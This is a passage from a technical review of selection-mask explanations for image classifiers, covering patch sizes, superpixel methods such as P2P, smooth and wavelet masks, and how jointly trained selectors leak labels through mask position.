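and the minimum is at p₁ = 1 and p₀ = 1/3. The network has found the white patch and is certain about it, but its average for the whole image is (3 × 1/3 + 1)/4 = 1/2, which is no decision at all. A selector that showed only the white patch would not have this problem, so PatchNet's losses with small patches may overstate what a selection mask would lose.

Small patches can even improve accuracy. On photographs of cracked and perforated surfaces, PatchNet with 31 × 31 patches reached 90.0%, compared with 75.0% for the ordinary network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute this to the holes repeating across each picture, which gives the network many examples per image. The dataset had only 80 training pictures per class.

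They also report that smaller patches give sharper maps, and the example pictures support this. But when they compared the 11 × 11 maps of 354 normal nuclei with a stain that marks condensed DNA, which is associated with the onset of cancer, the agreement was 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. The stain marks only one of the features that could matter, so the low agreement does not prove the maps wrong, but it gives no reason to trust them because they are sharp.

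Another option is to combine several patch sizes. *Hierarchical Salient Patch Identification for Interpretable Fundus Disease Localization* (Peng, He and Hu, 2024) does this to find diseased areas in photographs of the retina, where the damage varies in size and often lies in several places. The method trains a coarse soft mask to keep a trained classifier's output close to the original while the mask values shrink, then selects the patch with the highest value. It blacks out that patch and searches again, for a fixed number of rounds. It then repeats the whole procedure on grids of other sizes, and keeps a patch from the main grid only if it overlaps patches selected on enough of the other grids.

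This removes patches selected only because of one particular grid, which is the weakness that the shifted stroke exposed. But the overlap test is lenient because one shared pixel is enough, and coarse grids pass it more easily than fine ones. Four rounds on a 2 × 2 grid, for example, would select the whole image and so confirm any patch. Peng and colleagues also enlarge the soft mask smoothly during training to avoid sharp edges, and mark square patches only afterwards, so the training does not test whether the marked squares would be enough for the classifier.

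Some classifiers have a built-in patch size. A vision transformer cuts its input into fixed squares, commonly 16 × 16 pixels, so a 224 × 224 photograph becomes 196 patches. A mask on the same grid can drop whole patches from the input, with no need to fill in the hidden pixels. A finer or shifted grid leaves some of the transformer's patches partly hidden, and the hidden pixels then need replacement values.

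Radhakrishnan and colleagues say that the patch size has to suit the scale of the features in the data, and that knowledge of the field can often settle it. If the patches are too small, a network may pick up only the area of a structure, and if they are too large, the features interact in complicated ways. Knowledge of the field seems the right place to start, because the width of a pen stroke or the usual size of a lesion is known before anyone trains a selector. Fixing the size on that basis, then repeating the selection with one other size and a shifted grid, protects against choosing a patch size because its mask looks best. Fine detail also matters. When Bergner and colleagues shrank their road photographs to about a third of the original side length, the accuracy of an ordinary network fell from 84.1% to 76.3%, because distant signs lost the details that tell them apart.

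### What a selected patch says about its pixels

A selected 3 × 3 patch appears in a figure as a small coloured square. With SUWR, which rules out leakage, the square shows that the predictor received these nine pixel values and nothing from outside the selected squares. Some of the nine values may not have affected the prediction.

Oosterhuis and colleagues follow SUWR through a picture of a sandal and a picture of a boot. The predictions already differ at the second step, and they trace this difference to a single pixel in the top left corner of the lower patch. If the same patches are visible in both images and agree in every pixel but one, only that pixel can have caused the predictions to differ, because the predictor receives no other information.

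The patch alone would not have been enough to identify the pixel without comparing the two images. This comparison explains only the difference between the two predictions. The other eight pixels of the patch did not help distinguish the sandal from the boot at that step, but they may have helped rule out shirts and trousers for both images.

The bag is the opposite case. SUWR correctly classified it from four patches, three on its edges and an empty one above it. An empty patch can be evidence if the predictor can tell it from a hidden one, though a person may take its selection for a mistake. One at the top of the picture might count against a garment that would cover that area, although Oosterhuis and colleagues don't test what the patch ruled out. A patch is empty only if all nine of its pixels are, so the evidence comes from all nine together, and it makes little sense to ask which of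 them mattered. In the figure, the same kind of square marks this patch and the one that separated the sandal from the boot.

An experiment can determine what an empty patch contributed. In their appendix, Oosterhuis and colleagues used SUWR to select 3 × 3 patches from an image of a handwritten 3. After three patches, the predictor had ruled out every digit except 3 and 8. The fourth patch was blank, and the prediction became 3. When they filled that patch with grey pixels and left the rest of the image unchanged, the prediction became 8. SUWR chooses the fourth patch before it has access to the contents, so the change could not affect which patch it chose, and the comparison isolates the effect of the contents.

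The result shows that the blankness of the patch decided between 3 and 8, but not how much grey it takes to reverse the answer. Finding out would take nine more runs of the predictor to change the pixels one at a time, or 511 to change them in every combination. Either is quick for a single 3 × 3 patch. An 8 × 8 patch has 64 single changes and too many combinations to try, so as patches get larger, it soon becomes impractical to test which pixels mattered jointly.

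The way a mask is drawn can help or mislead the reader. Chen and colleagues, who say they use 4 × 4 patches "for better visualization", colour the pixels inside a selected patch red where the pen stroke is and blue where it isn't. This shows whether a patch contains ink, background or both, but not which of them the classifier used. Yi and colleagues divide each patch's score equally among its 64 pixels in their maps. Their method never measured the pixels separately, so an even colour inside a patch doesn't show that its pixels matter equally.

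If there is no leakage, the predictor used no pixel in a hidden patch, but the patch may still contain good evidence. Another patch may have already supplied the same information, or one informative pixel out of nine may not have justified the penalty for selecting the whole patch.

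## Using image regions and shape constraints to keep the selection compact

Square patches have the same borders in every image, so a patch may cut through an object or join part of it to the background. Researchers have tried two approaches that avoid this problem without selecting scattered pixels. Some divide each image into regions that follow its content and select whole regions. Others select pixels, or components such as edges and textures, but restrict the form a mask can take.

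### Regions that follow the content of the image

A superpixel is a region of similar neighbouring pixels. The most common way to compute superpixels is SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), which *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes. SLIC first places a chosen number of centres evenly across the image. It assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, measuring distance with three coordinates for colour and two for position, so a pixel joins a centre that is both close to it and similar in colour. Then it moves each centre to the average of its pixels and repeats the last two steps until the result changes little. The resulting regions are roughly equal in size, and their borders tend to run along edges in the picture. Giving position more weight relative to colour makes the regions squarer, but their borders then follow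 edges less closely.

SLIC does not use the classifier to form its regions. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (2024) argues that this can mislead the reader, because regions that follow visible edges may separate out parts that are irrelevant to the network and miss the parts that it uses. The paper proposes grouping pixels by the classifier's internal activations instead. This requires access to the internals of a trained classifier, and it would be awkward for a predictor still in training, whose activations keep changing.

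Still, SLIC regions seem to be better units than squares. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, compared a 7 × 7 grid with 49 SLIC regions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. They made heatmaps by hiding regions and recording how the class probability changed. To score a heatmap, they removed pixels in order of importance, once starting with the least important and once with the most important, and took the difference between the two average class probabilities. A larger difference means the heatmap ranks the pixels better. SLIC regions raised this score by 2.2 to 2.9 percentage points with four standard formulas for turning the recorded changes into a heatmap. Switching formulas on the same regions changed the score by at most 1.2 points. The comparison covers heatmaps, not yes-or-no masks, and Pihlgren and Främling say nobody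 knows how well such scores track usefulness to people.

### How P2P selects regions

P2P, short for "From Pixels to Perception", is the region-based method of Vandenhirtz and Vogt. It trains a selector and a predictor together on this objective:

maximise p(y | xₘ) subject to (1/HW) Σⱼ mⱼ|Rⱼ| ≤ τ

H and W are the height and width of the image, |Rⱼ| is the number of pixels in region j, and mⱼ is the mask's value for that region, either 1 or 0. The threshold τ is the largest share of the image that the mask may show.

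SLIC first divides the 224 × 224 image into about 100 regions. They average about 500 pixels each, which is the area of a 22 × 22 square. Their number and shape differ from image to image, while the selector is a network with a fixed output format. P2P gets round this by having the selector produce a score for every pixel and then averaging the scores within each region:

μⱼ = (1/|Rⱼ|) × the sum of μ(x) over the pixels in Rⱼ

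The average μⱼ sets the probability of showing region j, and a score of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half. A pixel can no longer appear without the rest of its region, whatever its own score was.

During training, P2P then makes a random yes-or-no draw for each region. A slight change in a region's probability usually leaves the outcome of a plain random draw unchanged, so the selector would get no signal to learn from. P2P therefore uses the Gumbel-Softmax trick, a standard method that replaces the abrupt choice with a steep but smooth function of the probability and some random noise. After training, P2P instead shows every region whose probability exceeds 0.5.

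The limit on size enters the training loss through the expected share of shown pixels, p̄ = (1/HW) Σⱼ pⱼ|Rⱼ|, where pⱼ is the probability of showing region j. The full loss is

−log p(y | xₘ) − λ₁ log(1 − p̄) + λ₂‖Σ‖₁

and the middle term applies only while p̄ is above τ. Vandenhirtz and Vogt set λ₁ to 10. With τ = 0.2 and an expected share of 0.3, the penalty is about 3.6, and it disappears once the share falls to 0.2. From then on, the selector gains nothing by hiding more, whereas the penalised objective with a constant λ rewards every further unit it hides.

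The penalty is based on the number of selected pixels because a penalty per region would favour large regions. A region of 1,000 pixels would then add the same penalty as one of 250, so the selector could show four times as much of the image without increasing the penalty.

The last term of the loss applies to the part of P2P that learns how regions relate. Besides the score, the selector gives each region three numbers, Eⱼ, again averaged over its pixels. The covariance between two regions is the dot product Σⱼₖ = Eⱼ · Eₖ. If it is positive, their probabilities tend to rise and fall together in the random draws, so training tends to try the two regions as a pair. The three numbers can also be used as red, green and blue values to show the learned relations as an image. In one example, a leaf in the foreground has a different colour from the leaves behind it, although they all look similar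 in the photograph. Vandenhirtz and Vogt report no version of P2P without these relations, so it is unclear how much the relations contribute.

Finally, P2P decides for each image how much to show:

τ = the smallest τ′ for which the highest class probability given xₘ is at least δ

Here δ is the certainty the user requires. To make the selector work at any threshold, Vandenhirtz and Vogt draw τ at random between 0.05 and 1 for each training image and pass it to the selector. When P2P classifies a new image, it starts with a small τ and raises it in steps until the predictor's certainty reaches δ. The selector recomputes its scores at each step, so a larger mask may not contain the previous one.

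The rule checks whether any class has reached δ, regardless of which one. Vandenhirtz and Vogt point out that if P2P instead enlarged the mask until the predictor agreed with the answer for the whole image, it would be untrue to say that the prediction came from the selection at that threshold.

### Certainty and the choice of superpixels

The required certainty has a large effect on the size of the mask, as Vandenhirtz and Vogt found by varying it.

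| Data set | Pixels shown at δ = 0.80 | Accuracy | Pixels shown at δ = 0.99 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13.20% | 85.66% | 23.51% | 94.45% |
| COCO-10 | 21.44% | 82.91% | 41.71% | 89.53% |
| ImageNet-9 | 15.22% | 87.13% | 30.19% | 94.42% |
| ImageNet | 48.31% | 68.70% | 72.99% | 70.23% |

On the three data sets with nine or ten classes, accepting 80% certainty roughly halves the mask and lowers accuracy by 6.6 to 8.8 points. A larger share of the smaller masks also falls on the labelled object. High certainty is much harder to reach on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, and at 99% the average mask shows nearly three quarters of the image. Vandenhirtz and Vogt report that giving every image the same share of visible pixels lowers accuracy because some images need more than others.

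The certainty is the predictor's own estimate, and it can be too high. On COCO-10 with δ = 0.99, P2P misclassifies more than 10% of the images. The predictor may never have reached 99% certainty on some of these, but an overconfident predictor will stop too early and leave out regions that could have corrected the prediction.

Vandenhirtz and Vogt also replaced SLIC with Watershed, another superpixel algorithm. Accuracy fell from 94.42% to 93.95% on ImageNet-9 and rose from 89.53% to 90.05% on COCO-10. In preliminary runs, SLIC's settings made little difference as long as it produced more than about 20 regions. They conclude that the exact algorithm matters little. However, both algorithms follow the content of the image, and the paper has no run with fixed squares of a similar size, which would test its main argument against patches. The heatmap scores of Pihlgren and Främling are only indirect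 evidence for that argument.

### Constraints on the shape of a pixel mask

A method can also keep pixels as its units and add a total variation penalty, which on a yes-or-no mask charges μ for every pixel side on the boundary. With the usual λ per pixel, showing one more pixel then costs

λ + μ(4 − 2t)

where t is the number of its four neighbours that the mask already shows. An isolated pixel costs λ + 4μ, while a pixel added to a straight edge costs λ + 2μ. For a hidden pixel in the middle of a shown area, the cost is λ − 4μ. That is negative if μ is more than a quarter of λ, so the method will show this pixel even if the classifier has no use for it.

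Another constraint is to optimise a coarse mask and enlarge it smoothly. A 28 × 28 mask for a 224 × 224 image has 784 adjustable values instead of 50,176, and each affects an area at least eight pixels wide. Fong and Vedaldi used both constraints in 2017 to suppress the fine patterns that mislead a network, but they then had several weights to balance.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, avoid balancing mask area against class score by fixing the area in advance. They search a set of sufficiently smooth masks for the one that covers a given fraction *a* of the image and gives the highest class score, then repeat the search for other values of *a*. They call the mask with the smallest area that reaches a chosen score Φ₀ an extremal perturbation. This mask is useful because it also describes the smaller masks in the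 set, none of which reaches Φ₀.

The extremal area is the size of the smallest smooth mask that reaches the required score, because the search covers only smooth masks. A scattered mask may reach the same score with far fewer pixels, as the sparse CIFAR-10 selections of Carter and colleagues suggest.

Ganjdanesh and colleagues designed the selector RB-AEM to replace the separate decision for every pixel. It builds a shape into the selection probabilities by predicting a mean, which places the selection in the image, and an expansion, which determines how far it spreads. Neighbouring pixels therefore have similar probabilities without the selector having to learn this from data.

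This constraint did not help in Vandenhirtz and Vogt's experiments. RB-AEM reached 81.67% accuracy on ImageNet-9, well below REAL-X, which has no such constraint. Only 32.52% of its selected pixels lay on the object, a smaller share than a random mask would have. On CIFAR-10 its average accuracy was 78.04%, with a standard deviation of 23 points over ten training runs, so some runs must have failed badly. Vandenhirtz and Vogt suspect that RB-AEM relies on the random draws. If the selection spreads widely, the probabilities are nearly equal over a large area, and drawing pixels from them gives something close to an even grid. However, Vandenhirtz and Vogt have a competing method, and they used different networks from the ones Ganjdanesh and colleagues designed RB-AEM for.

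### Selecting edges and textures instead of pixels

A mask over pixels or regions must show everything at a location or nothing, so it can't separate a pattern that matters from an irrelevant one beneath it. A smoothness constraint makes this worse because it stops the mask from changing quickly from one pixel to the next. In *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues proposed CartoonX, which selects wavelet components instead.

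A wavelet transform rewrites an image as a very coarse version of itself plus differences at several scales. Masking these differences can remove texture while keeping a step in brightness, or the reverse, which a pixel mask cannot do. For example, a row of four pixels with the values 9, 7, 3 and 5 has an average of 6. The left pair averages 8 and the right pair 4, so the coarse difference is +2 on the left and −2 on the right. Within the pairs, the fine differences are +1 and −1 on the left, and −1 and +1 on the right. Hiding the fine differences leaves the step in brightness (8, 8, 4, 4), and hiding the coarse difference leaves the texture (7, 5, 5, 7).

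CartoonX looks for a soft mask s over these components:

minimise the average of d(Φ(x), Φ(y)) + λ‖s‖₁, where y = f(h ⊙ s + v ⊙ (1 − s))

Here h is the set of image components, and f turns components back into an image. The noise v has the same average and spread as the real components at each scale, and d measures how much the output of the trained classifier Φ changes. The search starts with a mask that shows everything and adjusts it over 2,000 steps, using 64 noise samples per step.

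CartoonX produces a picture that has to be read differently from a pixel mask. A few coarse components can cover a large area with a blur, so the presence of a blurred area means little. Sharp detail takes many components, so any detail that remains was probably important to the classifier. In a photograph classified as "sports car", the car stays sharp while an SUV and some dogs are blurred. Another photograph, of a man holding a dog, is classified as "diaper". Its CartoonX picture looks like a man holding a baby, which suggests why the classifier made the mistake.

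Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues also show failures, including pictures of a vulture and a goldfinch that nobody could interpret. They note that the classifier may have based those decisions on something uninterpretable, so the method may not have caused the failures.

ShearletX, the later method by Kolek and colleagues, replaces wavelets with shearlets, elongated patterns that can point in many directions and represent an edge with fewer components. It also adds a second penalty, on the total brightness of the rebuilt image, to remove the leftover blur. ShearletX can show a harp without the child who is playing it, while the smooth pixel mask for the same photograph can't separate the two. In a picture of clothes hangers that a network misclassified as a crab, it reveals the shape of a crab. It takes about five times as long to compute as the smooth masks of Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi.

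Kolek and colleagues prove that hiding shearlet components cannot create an edge that was absent from the original image. In their proof, the components shrink slowly at finer scales only where there is an edge, and a mask can make them smaller but cannot make them shrink more slowly. The theorem applies to idealised images with unlimited resolution. On real images, ShearletX produced slightly more artificial edges than smooth pixel masks and far fewer than unconstrained pixel masks.

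The theorem doesn't rule out new objects, because removing edges can create them too. In one CartoonX example, a dog sits on a chair with a leopard pattern, and the classifier labels the image "Egyptian cat". The explanation joins the dog's head to parts of the chair, which look like the body and legs of a cat. This cat may be what the network detected, or the search may have assembled it while looking for whatever would preserve the label.

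### Searching for groups of regions

Several recent methods search for a small group of regions that a trained classifier needs, without training a selector. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) looks for sets of SLIC superpixels that keep at least 90% of the class score when everything else is blurred, and from which no superpixel can be dropped. It often finds more than one such set in an image. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) starts from a heatmap and shows a whole superpixel when enough of its pixels score highly, because the high-scoring pixels alone can form very fragmented areas. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) divides the image into a few rectangular blocks instead of regions based on its content, measures how responsible each block is for the classifier's output, and subdivides only the important ones.

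None of these rules requires the selected regions to touch. Halmazňa (2026), in *Vysvětlitelnost modelů pro zpracování obrazu pomocí lokální selekce vlastností*, a bachelor's thesis, makes this a strict condition. Its method treats regions as points in a network, links those that share a border, and allows only selections in which every region can be reached from every other through selected ones. The score of a selection R is the fall in log-odds when R is hidden:

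S(R) = log(p / (1 − p)) for the whole image, minus the same quantity with R hidden

where p is the class probability. Log-odds are more sensitive than probabilities when the classifier is very sure. A fall from 0.999 to 0.990 is less than one percentage point, but it lowers the log-odds from 6.9 to 4.6.

The search starts from a promising region and adds neighbouring regions one at a time. The best version tested chooses each neighbour by completing the selection at random many times and favouring the neighbours that led to high scores. It tests up to about 100,000 masked images per selection. For ImageNet photographs, Halmazňa used small hexagonal tiles whose boundaries don't depend on the image content, so only the rule that tiles must connect keeps the selection compact.

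In one failure, the selection wraps around a bird's head to join two separate features, and it includes the tiles in between only because the rule requires the selection to be connected. In another, the search began in the background of a mushroom picture and stayed there. In a third, the method hid its chosen area in a picture of a bathing cap, and the classifier labelled the result "jigsaw puzzle". Halmazňa suggests that the network had relied on a texture, but a flat hole shaped like joined hexagons may itself look like a puzzle piece.

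### Whether the compact shape comes from the classifier

An objection to all these methods is that they force their masks to be compact, so even a classifier that relies on a texture spread over the whole picture would get a compact mask. The constraint alone can explain what the mask shows at the pixel in the middle of a shown area and at the bridge around the bird's head.

Halmazňa ran the same search ten times on each of 30 photographs. The drop in log-odds varied by only 5% to 10%, but the selections differed a good deal. With 15 tiles, two runs shared 55% of the tiles that either selected, and with 90 tiles they shared 35%. Many different compact areas therefore lower the log-odds by about the same amount, and a reader who sees one of them doesn't learn about the others. This also weakens the superpixel ablation of Vandenhirtz and Vogt. The paper compares only averages, and similar accuracy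 with SLIC and Watershed does not mean that the two versions selected the same parts.

P2P can be defended against this objection in a way the searches can't, because its predictor receives only the selected regions. Its output therefore depends on their content, however they were chosen. If the constraint forced the selector to leave out essential evidence, accuracy should fall. On ImageNet-9, P2P is about as accurate as a network that receives whole images, and on ImageNet it is 2.5 points less accurate at the 80% certainty setting. Selecting whole regions also doesn't force the selector to choose the labelled object. In randomly chosen examples, Vandenhirtz and Vogt noticed teddy bears and pillows in images of the class "bed", and people facing the camera in images of the class "fish". They present these as possible shortcuts to investigate, and argue that such hypotheses would be much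 harder to form from scattered pixels.

Even for P2P, the reply doesn't establish, any more than it does for patches, which pixels inside a selected region the predictor used. It also assumes that the predictor learns nothing about the hidden regions from the choice and outline of the selected ones.

Predictors also do well on an even grid, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the choice of regions mattered. Vandenhirtz and Vogt don't report the natural control, which is a predictor trained on randomly chosen superpixels that cover the same share of the image. P2P's selections fall on the object far more often than chance, so they are not arbitrary, but the control would show how much choosing good regions improves accuracy.

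For a finished classifier, the reply fails because the classifier was not trained with the selection. If several parts of the image are each sufficient, the constraint partly determines which one the reader sees, and it may exclude a scattered set that the classifier relied on more heavily. Training P2P on the same data doesn't solve this, because its masks explain its own predictor rather than the classifier already in use.

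Repeating the search with different region borders and starting points is a more useful check on the mask than loosening the constraint, which also lets in the fine patterns that mislead networks. Parts that appear in every run are less likely to be a product of one set of borders, but they may still reflect the requirement that every mask be compact.

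## How the classifier can use what the mask hides

P2P's predictor receives only the selected regions, but it can use their positions as well as their contents. The selector chooses those positions after processing the whole image, so they can carry information about the hidden parts. If the selector shows different places for dogs and for cats, the predictor can learn to tell the two apart by position alone, even though the contents of the visible regions look like the evidence for its answer.

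Training can produce such a code without anyone designing it. Suppose that early on, the selector shows one pixel slightly more often for 3s than for other digits. The predictor lowers its loss by treating that pixel as a sign of a 3. Training adjusts the selector to lower the same loss, so the selector shows the pixel for more 3s and fewer other digits, which makes the pixel an even better sign. In the end, the predictor outputs "3" whenever that pixel is visible, almost regardless of its brightness.

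### One pixel per digit

Jethani and colleagues demonstrated the problem with L2X, Chen and colleagues' method, on images of all ten handwritten digits. They trained its selector and predictor together on 60,000 images, with budgets from 1 to 200 pixels per image. On 10,000 new images, the version limited to one pixel per image was 96.0% accurate, compared with 97.8% for a network that received whole images.

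A single pixel of a digit reveals very little about which digit it is. When Jethani and colleagues gave the same pixels to EVAL-X, an evaluator they had trained separately from the selector, it got only 11.4% of the digits right, barely more than by guessing. Nearly all of L2X's accuracy therefore came from the agreement between its two networks. The selector had classified the digit from the whole image, and the predictor recovered the answer from the pixel's position.

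L2X manages this even though black filling limits what the selector can signal. If the background is stored as zero, the classifier can tell which pixel was selected only when that pixel has some ink on it. The selector must then either pick an inked pixel whose position stands for the right digit or leave the picture entirely black, which serves as one more signal.

Jethani and colleagues kept the smallest budget whose accuracy was within 5% of full-image accuracy. For L2X, this rule picked the one-pixel version. A code needs fewer pixels than real evidence does, so a search for the sparsest accurate mask will tend to find the code.

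Other methods have the same problem as L2X. Jethani and colleagues also built a control called BASE-X, which is optimised in the same way as their own method, REAL-X, but trains the selector and predictor together. It was 92.8% accurate, and for 1s and 7s it showed only a few pixels or none. An empty mask can also act as a signal, and it adds no penalty. INVASE, an earlier method by Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar that also trains the two networks together, selected much the same pixels for every digit. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to poor optimisation when there are many pixels to choose from. When the networks are trained together, they can lower their loss by using the mask as a code, but training may not find the code with the smallest penalty.

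### How many answers a position can name

Jethani and colleagues prove that a code is the best solution to the penalised objective under fairly mild conditions. If the image determines its class with certainty, there are no more classes than units, and every extra unit shown raises the penalty, then the best possible selector and predictor show at most one unit per image.

The proof constructs a code that assigns each class its own unit. The selector works out the class from the whole image and shows only that class's unit, and the predictor looks up which class the unit stands for. This pair always predicts the correct class, so no other pair can have a lower prediction loss. Any pair that shows more units has a higher penalty, so it scores worse overall.

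With a penalty of λ = 0.01 per pixel, a mask that shows 20 pixels of real evidence and gives the right class a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 0.051 and a penalty of 0.20, for a total of 0.251. A perfect one-pixel code has a total of 0.01, so the objective strongly favours the code. Researchers add the penalty to get small, readable masks, but it also pushes the selector towards the code.

The proof assumes that the predictor can always distinguish hidden units from visible ones. It also describes the best solution, which training may never reach, although the one-pixel result shows that training can get close to it.

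We can measure how much information a mask can encode in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Naming one of ten classes takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. Choosing one of the 784 pixels in a 28 × 28 image can encode up to log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, nearly three times as much. If the image is cut into larger patches, the numbers are as follows.

| Unit | Units in the image | Bits in the choice of one unit | Units a mask may need to show to name any of ten digits |
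|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 784 | 9.6 | 1 |
| 3 × 3 patch | 81 | 6.3 | 1 |
| 4 × 4 patch | 49 | 5.6 | 1 |
| 7 × 7 patch | 16 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 14 × 14 patch | 4 | 2.0 | 2 |

The count of 81 leaves out the last row and column of pixels, which whole 3 × 3 patches can't cover. Larger patches reduce how much information the choice of mask can carry, but they don't eliminate it. Even with four patches, eleven masks show at most two patches (one shows none, four show one and six show two), which is enough to give each of the ten digits its own mask.

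A mask can carry more information when it is allowed to show more patches. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the choice of four patches out of 49 can carry about 17.7 bits, while telling a 3 from an 8 takes only one. With 100 regions, roughly the number P2P uses, 5,051 different masks show at most two regions, which is enough to give each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes its own mask.

P2P trains its selector and predictor together, so it has this channel too. We can't tell from its good localisation scores whether it uses the channel, because a selector could show the ear of every terrier and the tail of every spaniel. The selected pixels would then all lie on the dog, but their position would reveal the breed. These bit counts are upper limits, though, and two networks may actually exchange far fewer.

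Real images often leave some doubt about their class, and the first proof doesn't cover that case. Jethani and colleagues extend it by letting each mask stand for a list of class probabilities instead of a single class. With 784 pixels, there are 307,721 masks that show at most two of them. One mask could mean "certainly a 3" and another "70% a 3 and 30% an 8", so a predictor that is suitably unsure about difficult images may still be decoding its probabilities from the mask.

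### Features that decide what else matters

A mask can also show only relevant features and still leave out an important one. This happens with switch features, which determine which other features matter. In an example from Ellinson and colleagues, when the temperature is below 20°C, a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate. At 20°C or above, it depends on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea. Temperature matters every day, but a selector can leave it out, because a mask that shows hot chocolate sales already reveals that the day was cold.

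Jethani and colleagues call these control flow features and give a medical example. Troponin is a substance in the blood that indicates heart injury. If a patient with chest pain has an abnormal level, a heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. When a mask hides the troponin result and shows either the scan or the X-ray, the predictor can infer the result from which image is shown, but a doctor who reads the explanation doesn't learn that troponin played a part.

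Their proof considers data in which a switch picks one of several rules, each using a different set of features. It compares a selector that shows the switch and the active rule's features with one that shows only the active rule's features. The predictor can identify the rule from the set of features it receives, so both selectors allow equally good predictions. The second has a lower penalty because it shows fewer features, so the optimal mask never shows the switch.

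To test this, Jethani and colleagues used artificial data in which each input is a list of eleven random numbers. They defined three rules for producing a label, the first using numbers 1 and 2, the second 3 to 6, and the third 7 to 10. Each data set combines two of these rules, and the sign of the eleventh number determines which one applies to a given input. A correct explanation would therefore always include the eleventh number. The table shows the percentage of inputs for which each method included it.

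| Numbers used by the two rules | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 3–6 | 24.3% | 41.1% | 35.0% | 100% |
| 1–2 and 7–10 | 31.2% | 47.2% | 24.5% | 100% |
| 3–6 and 7–10 | 61.5% | 37.6% | 27.2% | 100% |

Accuracy scores did not reveal the problem, since INVASE and BASE-X were within 1.2 percentage points of REAL-X on all three data sets and slightly ahead of it on two. REAL-X trains its predictor on random masks, so the predictor cannot learn what the selector's choices mean.

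The proof predicts that the first three methods never show the switch, but all three sometimes did. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's result to incomplete optimisation. L2X has a fixed budget and no penalty, so it gains nothing by leaving out the switch when there is room for it. The budgets fit this explanation, since L2X had four places on the first two data sets, where one of the rules fills all four, and five on the third. When Oosterhuis and colleagues ran L2X with five places on the first two combinations of rules, it showed the switch for 56.5% and 51.0% of inputs.

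### When hiding a feature gives away its value

The café example depends on the two rules using different features. Ellinson and colleagues prove that a switch can disappear even if the rules use the same features, and even if there are no rules to choose between. The answer only has to depend on which range the feature falls in, not on its exact value within that range. They give another example in which an ice cream seller makes sales only at 25°C or above, so temperature determines the answer directly.

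The proof starts with a correct selector, which always shows the temperature, and changes it to hide the temperature on every cold day. The predictor learns that a hidden temperature means a cold day. Its predictions are as good as before, and the masks are smaller on cold days, so the altered selector and its predictor score better on the objective than the correct pair.

The same trick works with any of the ranges, and hiding the most common one omits the feature most often. This gives a lower bound on how often a selector can leave out the feature without any loss of accuracy:

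achievable rate of omission ≥ the probability of the feature's most common range

For the artificial data, the switch is negative half the time, so the bound is 50%. If 90% of days were cold, the selector could hide the temperature on 90% of days. Ellinson and colleagues stress that the bound only proves that such a selector exists. Training may not find it, and another selector might omit the feature even more often. In the tests by Jethani and colleagues, L2X exceeded the 50% bound, omitting the switch for as many as 75.7% of inputs.

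In their own runs on the same three data sets, Ellinson and colleagues found that INVASE identified the switch about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%, while REAL-X and their own method, Hide&Seek, had a median of 100%. Hide&Seek's random filling makes it hard for the predictor to detect that a feature is hidden. INVASE found 90%, 83% and 90% of the relevant features on the three data sets. When Ellinson and colleagues added the missing switch by hand, these figures rose to at least 99.8%, so almost everything INVASE had missed was the switch.

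Whether a digit is a 3 or an 8 depends mostly on whether there is ink on the left, and much less on how dark the ink is. A selector could show the left side of every 8 and hide it for every 3. The predictor would then treat a hidden left side as having no ink, and someone looking at the masks of the 3s would wrongly conclude that the left side didn't affect the answer.

### Label leakage and feature leakage

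Oosterhuis and colleagues turn these observations into definitions. Write x_S for the values that the mask m shows, x_H for the values it hides, and y for the label. A selector has no label leakage if

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x_S, and the selector chose m)

for every mask it can produce. The left side is what the shown values alone say about the label. The right side adds the knowledge that this particular selector chose to show them. If that knowledge changes the probabilities, the choice itself carried information about the label.

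Feature leakage is the same idea applied to the hidden values. A selector has none if

p(x_H | x_S) = p(x_H | x_S, and the selector chose m)

Their example has two features, each 0 or 1, and the label is their sum. All four combinations are equally common.

| First feature | Second feature | Label | What the mask shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | the first feature, which is 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | the second feature, which is 1 |
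| 1 | 0 | 1 | the second feature, which is 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |

In the first row, a predictor that receives a 1 for the first feature and hasn't learned how the selector works should give labels 1 and 2 equal probability, because the second feature could be 0 or 1. But this selector shows the first feature only when both features are 1. A predictor that has learned this can infer with certainty that the label is 2, which is label leakage, and that the hidden feature is 1, which is feature leakage.

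In the last row, the mask shows no values. Someone who didn't know the selector's rule would give the labels 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, but the rule implies that the label is 0. Over the four rows, the selector shows three of the eight values, and the predictor is always right. A predictor that used only the values shown could be right at most half the time.

Oosterhuis and colleagues then derive the condition that a selector must meet to have neither kind of leakage:

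p(m | x_S) = p(m | x_S, x_H, y)

To avoid leakage, the probability of choosing a mask must depend only on the values that the mask shows. If two images agree on all of those values, the selector must be equally likely to choose that mask for both. The selector in the table fails this test because the combinations (1, 1) and (1, 0) have the same first feature, but it chooses the mask that shows only that feature for one of them and never for the other. One such pair is enough to prove leakage, while proving its absence requires ruling out every possible pair.

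For a selector that receives only the image, label leakage can arise only through feature leakage, because a choice that reveals nothing about the hidden values can't reveal anything about the label either. Feature leakage can occur without label leakage, for example when a mask reveals the colour of a wall that has no bearing on the class. Oosterhuis and colleagues argue that because features and labels are normally correlated, preventing label leakage without also preventing feature leakage seems infeasible.

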